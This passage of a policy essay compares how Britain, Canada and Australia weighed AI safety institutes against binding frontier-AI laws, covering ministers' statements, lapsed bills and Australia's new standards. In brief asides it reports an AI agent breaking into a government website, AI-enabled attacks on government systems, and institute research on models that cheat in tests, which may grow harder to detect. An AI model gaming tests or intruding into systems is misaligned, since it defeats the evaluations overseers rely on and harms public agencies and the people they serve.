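Ministers kept open the option of a law without committing to one. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if that became the right mechanism. He said the priority was public safety "rather than obsessing only with the mechanism", and called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He added that Britain shared this access only with the United States. This is the closest a British minister has come to giving the institute's work as a reason to delay legislation.

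The institute's access to models is less secure than Narayan suggested. In October he announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Voluntary testing in Britain therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies. A British law might not have helped much, since an American company could hardly hand over a model that its own government had told it not to share.

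ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying that the government's plans on incident reports, set out in the same speech, included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Four days earlier, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. If she is right, disagreement among ministers explains the delay better than satisfaction with the institute does.

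### Canada's lapsed act

Canada proposed a binding law before it created an AI safety institute. François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The government announced the institute in April 2024, and Champagne launched it that November, while the bill was still before a parliamentary committee. He probably did not want the institute as a way to avoid a law, since he kept pursuing the bill for nine months after the institute was announced.

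The act lapsed in January 2025, when the governor general ended the parliamentary session at the request of Justin Trudeau, who had announced on 6 January that he would resign as prime minister. Every unfinished government bill lapsed with the session, so the act's end had little to do with AI. But it had been in committee since the spring of 2023 and had many critics, so it might have failed anyway.

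It is harder to say why the next government did not bring back the bill. Canada was one of several countries that began to focus more on AI's economic benefits as Trump took office, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). That shift would explain the decision even if the institute had no influence on it.

In September 2026, someone at a Montreal conference asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whether AI poses an existential risk. He replied that "we've already taken a lot of action" and pointed to the institute, which had received C$50 million in the national AI strategy. This is the clearest case in the three countries of a minister using an institute to show that the government is active. But he was asked about risk, not about why Canada had no law, and on the same day he called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing".

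He was also promising a regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, which would oversee private-sector privacy and a new social media act. If the bill passes, the commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reported that Solomon has also pointed to planned rules for AI chatbots. The Canadian government is evidently willing to put duties on technology companies, but its proposals do not focus on the dangers the institute studies.

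On frontier models, Solomon said in September that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In December, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on federal systems, he gave the institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence and said that a global AI safety board had become more urgent (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). So, at least in what ministers say, the substitute for a Canadian law may be an international body more than the institute.

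### Australia's guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, citing public demand. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened," he said in a release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024).

Tim Ayres replaced him the following May. On 25 November 2025 the government announced the institute, and a week later it published the National AI Plan, which relied on existing law. Ayres said the guardrails were on hold while the government decided their future, according to the Canberra news site Region (2025). The law firm King & Wood Mallesons pointed out in *Australia's AI Plan* that the plan did not explicitly rule out an AI act. The institute would only advise and would have no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety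 Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

Of the three countries, Australia in that week fits the replacement view best. The government announced a popular new body a week before it disappointed the supporters of guardrails, and it may well have been trying to lessen their disappointment. The Business Council of Australia had also asked for an institute, as one would expect if companies think an institute would cost them less than guardrails. But the campaigners who wrote to the government in March 2025 had asked for both an institute and guardrails, and the guardrails had lost their sponsor before ministers announced either decision.

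If the government meant the institute to replace a law, it served that purpose for less than a year. When Albanese announced the mandatory standards for frontier AI in November 2026, he called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" and said it could not be allowed to happen again, Information Age reported. He does not seem to have cited any findings from the institute.

The details also came from outside the institute. All six duties the government announced reflect recommendations in a parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The institute's role will come later, when it assesses models and advises the regulator.

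### Why Australia moved first

Australia, Britain and Canada all have an institute, so having one can't explain why only Australia has committed to a law for frontier AI. At least three other differences could. First, Australia has no leading AI developer, whereas Google DeepMind is based in London and Canada has Cohere. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warned in September that a few Silicon Valley companies might use regulation to "pull up the ladder behind them". Second, Australia learned that an American company's agent had broken into a government website. Britain and Canada also suffered apparently AI-enabled attacks on government systems, but only in late November, and investigators had not publicly identified who was responsible. Third, Albanese had already promised AI legislation in July.

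The economic explanation would rest on the missing industry, the incident explanation on the breach, and the domestic one on Albanese's earlier promise. Comparing the three countries can't show which explanation is right, because Australia differs from the other two on all three factors. Process tracing helps a little, since the July promise came before the government knew about the breach and the duty to report incidents came after.

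The comparison is more useful on a fourth difference, the age and size of the institutes. If institutes prepare laws by building up knowledge, Britain should have been ready first, because its institute is the most experienced. The institute had been testing models for two years when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Britain set aside about A$460 million for it in 2025, and Canada set aside about A$50 million over five years for its own, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Australia's institute was the newest of the three and had A$30 million, but Australia was the first to commit to a law.

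A defender of the view that institutes prepare the way for laws could reply that countries can learn from each other's institutes. The British institute publishes many of its findings, and Australian officials can read them without repeating the tests. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case that a country needs its own institute before it can legislate.

### Where law came first or alongside

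The EU proposed its AI Act almost three years before it created the AI Office to carry out the law. The Act gave officials a reason to build a testing body, whereas the preparation view holds that institutes come first and pave the way for laws. South Korea's institute opened only about a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, too late to have prepared it.

France's binding rules are the EU's, so none of the three jurisdictions with both an institute and a binding law had a working institute when the law was first proposed. As of early December 2026, there was no completed national example of an institute preparing the way for a binding law.

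The same cases count against a strong version of the replacement view. The EU and South Korea clearly wanted a law, and they also created testing bodies. States without an institute don't generally legislate more readily, either. Brazil and Switzerland had neither created an institute nor passed an AI law.

Institutes may not have had time to prepare a law. If the British government had proposed a law on the day its institute opened, and the law had taken 40 months, as the AI Act did, it would enter into force in March 2027.

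### Direct evidence of a link

A letter from the British institute to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is the best evidence so far that an institute can change a government's position. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham repeated this judgement to a committee of MPs on 30 November.

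He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails". These include developers reporting incidents promptly and independent experts carrying out checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

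The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in the same few days. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the columnist Tom Ough credited both with making Burnham take AI seriously. Burnham did not announce a domestic law for frontier AI. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that he acknowledged the existing approach might not always be enough. But he put his main effort into an agreement between G20 countries in November 2027.

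Findings from institutes are harder to trace into bills. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) discusses Sobel's superintelligence bill alongside the British institute's research on models that cheat in tests, which suggests that cheating may become harder to detect as models improve. But the connection is the article's own, and a campaign group, ControlAI, drafted the bill. The institute also avoids telling legislators what to do. The government said that the institute's trends report was not intended to recommend policy, so a minister could rely on the report's figures without the bill showing it.

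Statutory powers would link an institute more clearly to binding rules. A British parliamentarian argued in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* that "everyone involved knows" the British institute should have a statutory footing and regulatory powers. Three-quarters of the British public agreed that it should have such powers, according to YouGov polling in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. This counts against the view that institutes replace laws, because it means the institute had not satisfied public demand for rules. The institute still has no such powers. Even a statute would not be conclusive, since the American bill to put that country's institute into law is mainly about the institute itself, not duties for developers.

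Narayan and Solomon both presented their institutes as signs of progress, but neither said that an institute made a law unnecessary. Australia's 2025 plan came closer to that position, because it relied on existing law and an institute to address the risks. Even so, ministers described the guardrails as postponed, and Charlton presented the institute as a way to find out where new protections were needed.

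### Which view survives

The separate-causes view explains the most. A prime minister's resignation, a cabinet reshuffle, copyright and worry about Washington account for what happened to the three proposals, and none of them involved an institute. The order of events also varied, as it would if the causes were separate.

Once a government decides to legislate, an existing institute affects what it proposes, because the government already has a body that can test models. Labour's abandoned bill and Australia's plan both relied on their country's institute for this. The view that institutes prepare laws is therefore more convincing about the content of laws than about whether governments pass them. The view that institutes replace laws holds only in a weak form. An institute gives ministers a better answer when someone asks what they are doing, which may make delay easier to defend. It is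 unknown how much delay this has caused, if any.

Australia's bill will be the first good test of whether institutes prepare laws. If its definition of frontier AI or its testing duties draw on the institute's assessments, it will be the first national example of an institute preparing a law. If Parliament copies thresholds from California or the EU, the institute will have mattered less. If the bill fails or shrinks and ministers offer the institute more money at the same time, that could suggest they are using it as a substitute for the law.

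If Britain's institute lost access to frontier models again, the government's response would help show whether the institute is replacing law. A government that saw it as a substitute would have to legislate or admit that the substitute had stopped working. If the government did neither and public pressure stayed low, that would suggest the institute's existence reassures people whether or not it can do its job.

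The most direct evidence that institutes replace laws would be an options paper from late 2025 in which Australian officials recommended an institute because it would reduce pressure for guardrails. Cabinet records in Britain and Australia normally stay closed for about 20 years, so until the 2040s researchers will probably have to rely on leaks, parliamentary inquiries and former ministers' memoirs.
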